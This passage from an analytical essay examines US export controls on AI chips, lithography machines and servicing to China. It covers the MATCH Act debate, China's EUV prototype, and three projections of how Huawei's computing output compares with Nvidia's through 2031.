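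The limit would still restrict how many such chips they could get. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong have as much computing power as 600,000 H100s, or about two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. As long as Huawei can't meet demand, every imported chip adds to China's total computing power, even if it is weaker than Huawei's best. A chip threshold can therefore keep limiting that total for years after it stops affecting the lag in chip performance.

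Controls on tools and memory do not depend on the TPP of Chinese chips. A ban on EUV machines limits what SMIC can print whether Huawei's latest design has a TPP of 8,000 or 32,000. These controls weaken instead when Chinese companies can supply the same tools and memory in volume.

### Machines, parts and repairs

The MATCH Act, the proposed law on chipmaking tools and their servicing, would cover the immersion DUV machines that SMIC's advanced processes depend on. The act would give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Chinese fabs could use that time to stockpile machines, as they have before.

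A ban on selling lithography machines might, by itself, take a long time to limit AI chip production. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous commentator @lithos_graphein (2026), estimates that ASML would have to stop supporting about 350 advanced machines. If each could complete 2,000 advanced wafers a month, as SemiAnalysis calculated in 2023, the total would be 700,000 a month, more than ten times even the higher estimates of China's current advanced capacity. Most of the machines are presumably used for older kinds of chips, and a fab needs many other tools, but the government could move lithography machines to AI chips if it had to. A ban on parts and repairs would affect all 350 at once, so the servicing clause may matter more than the sales ban.

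Congress has attached the bill to the annual defence bill, but its fate is uncertain. Senator Ruben Gallego considers it too broad and said it might slip into next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch government wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies export, and that the European Union's trade commissioner has raised serious concerns. The commissioner wants allies to agree on controls instead of having them imposed.

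Most of the bonding tools that Huawei needs for stacking are not under export controls. According to Epoch AI, Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond single dies, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. These figures are consistent with Chinese firms stocking up before any controls are imposed, though they don't show who bought the machines or for what use.

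Governments can also give up controls in trade deals. In 2025 the United States restricted chip-design software for China much more broadly than before, then lifted the new limits less than two months later in a deal over rare earths, as Ahmad and Wagner recount. Huawei remained cut off because it was still on the trade blacklist. This reversal and those on the H20 and H200 mean that any forecast of how long the lead will last depends partly on predicting trade talks.

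### China's EUV machine

The most important control, the ban on selling EUV machines to China, would no longer hold China back if it could make its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and the team was struggling to match the precision optics that ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

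Even if a Chinese EUV prototype produced a working chip, mass production would still be far off. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. Chinese engineers should need less time because they know which approach works and can study parts from older ASML machines. But a production machine has to expose more than a hundred wafers an hour, day after day, with almost no errors, and a fab needs several. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to succeed only after 2030, which would leave SMIC dependent on DUV for the rest of the decade.

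### Whether controls speed up substitution

The main argument against the controls is that they push China to replace foreign technology sooner. Huang called them a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to 50%, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. He would rather have Chinese developers build on American technology. ASML similarly warns that the MATCH Act would accelerate China's own toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Both companies have money at stake, and China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales this year.

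The usual reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. Harjani notes that China's national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and another 200 billion in 2019, before the 2022 rules. The 2014 round is better evidence because the 2019 round came after Washington had blacklisted Huawei and begun pressing the Dutch to restrict EUV exports.

Chinese suppliers had money but lacked demanding customers, though. Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, and it had little reason to help SMIC improve until it lost access to TSMC. The controls forced Huawei to send its orders and engineers to Chinese suppliers, and it has since shipped several generations of phone chips without current Western design software. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed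 to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. So the controls probably sped up substitution, though they did not start it.

Even if export controls sped up China's effort to make its own chips, lifting them would not necessarily slow it down. In 2026 the United States offered to sell China H200s, and Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing kept most of them out to reduce its dependence on American technology, a policy that past controls may have hardened.

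Chinese firms have also replaced some foreign products much faster than others. They replaced Nvidia's weaker export chips within a few years, partly because they could still buy foreign machines, memory and parts. They have never been able to buy EUV machines, and more than six years after ASML's export licence expired, they had a prototype that had not produced working chips. Controls encourage substitution in both cases, but they can still preserve a lead for a decade or more when the technology is as hard to copy as EUV.

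### A fixed target and a lower ceiling

Chiang Shang-yi argued in 2023 that followers would have a fixed target if transistors at the frontier stopped improving. But SMIC would reach its own limit first, at about the projected N+5 process. TSMC's N2P is already 1.6 times as dense as N+5 would be, so SMIC would remain behind even if TSMC never made a denser process. SMIC's process would also be more expensive.

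A stall at TSMC would also take years to affect Nvidia's products. Moving from the B300's 5 nm class process to N2P would raise transistor density 1.9-fold, about as much as five years of progress at TSMC's recent pace. Nvidia has begun to use some of this gain with Rubin.

### Three scenarios to 2031

A simple projection shows how much the lead depends on transistors. It starts from Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, which put Nvidia's output at the equivalent of 23 million H100s and Huawei's at 880,000. It then multiplies each company's output every year by three growth factors, one for transistor density, one for packaging and design, and one for the number of chips.

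In the first scenario, Nvidia's transistors become 13% denser each year, TSMC's average pace between 2020 and 2025. Huawei's become 8% denser each year, which would take SMIC to roughly the density of N+5 by 2031. Packaging and design add 30% a year for both companies, and both make 50% more chips each year. The 30% and 50% rates are assumptions. With them, Nvidia's output grows 2.2-fold a year, close to the recent trend, and Huawei's reaches the equivalent of about 17 million H100s in 2030, near the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range.

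In the second scenario, Nvidia's transistors stop improving while everything else continues. In the third, neither company's chips improve, and Huawei doubles the number it makes every year, about its growth rate in 2026.

| | Frontier keeps its pace | Transistor gains stall | All per-chip gains stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's yearly growth (transistors, packaging and design, chips) | 13%, 30%, 50% | 0%, 30%, 50% | 0%, 0%, 50% |
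| Huawei's yearly growth (same order) | 8%, 30%, 50% | 8%, 30%, 50% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Gap between average chips in 2031 (6.6-fold in 2026) | 8.3-fold | 4.5-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Gap in total output in 2031 (26-fold in 2026) | 33-fold | 18-fold | 6-fold |
| Lag in total output in 2031 (about 4 years in 2026) | 4.4 years | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

Huawei lags by almost the same number of years in all three scenarios, although the gap in output ranges from 6-fold to 33-fold. When Nvidia grows more slowly, a given gap takes longer to build up, so a much smaller gap can represent the same number of years. Someone who measures the lead in years would therefore conclude that the controls had held in every scenario, even though the lead in total computing holds in the first and erodes badly in the third.

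If the controls are meant to keep China from doing a fixed task, they would have failed by 2031 in all three cases. Huawei's output that year would be equivalent to between 28 million and 36 million H100s, more than Nvidia makes in 2026. China could then use only Chinese chips to do any task that takes a year of Nvidia's current production, even without better algorithms.

In the third scenario, Huawei would have to make 48 million chips in 2031. With two 400 mm² dies in each chip and 43 good dies per wafer, that would take about 186,000 advanced wafers a month, nearly twice the capacity that China reportedly hopes to reach in the next year or two. If SMIC cut its defect density by two-thirds, 83,000 would be enough. Memory could still fall short, because Huawei would need enough for 32 times as many chips, while Epoch AI's optimistic case has Chinese HBM capacity growing 18-fold by the end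 of 2030. If Huawei's chip numbers grew only 50% a year, like Nvidia's, the gap would stay at 26-fold. To catch up completely by 2031, Huawei would have to multiply its chip output by 2.9 every year.

The projection leaves out software, smuggled and rented chips, any new controls, and memory bandwidth, where Huawei does better. Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up through stacking, better software, a more advanced process and much higher production, but considers this unlikely by 2030.

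In these scenarios, Huawei's chip volume affects the gap more than Nvidia's transistor progress does. If Nvidia's transistors stop improving entirely, the 2031 gap in output narrows by a factor of 1.8. If Huawei doubles the number of chips it makes every year instead of raising it by 50%, the gap narrows by a factor of 4.2.
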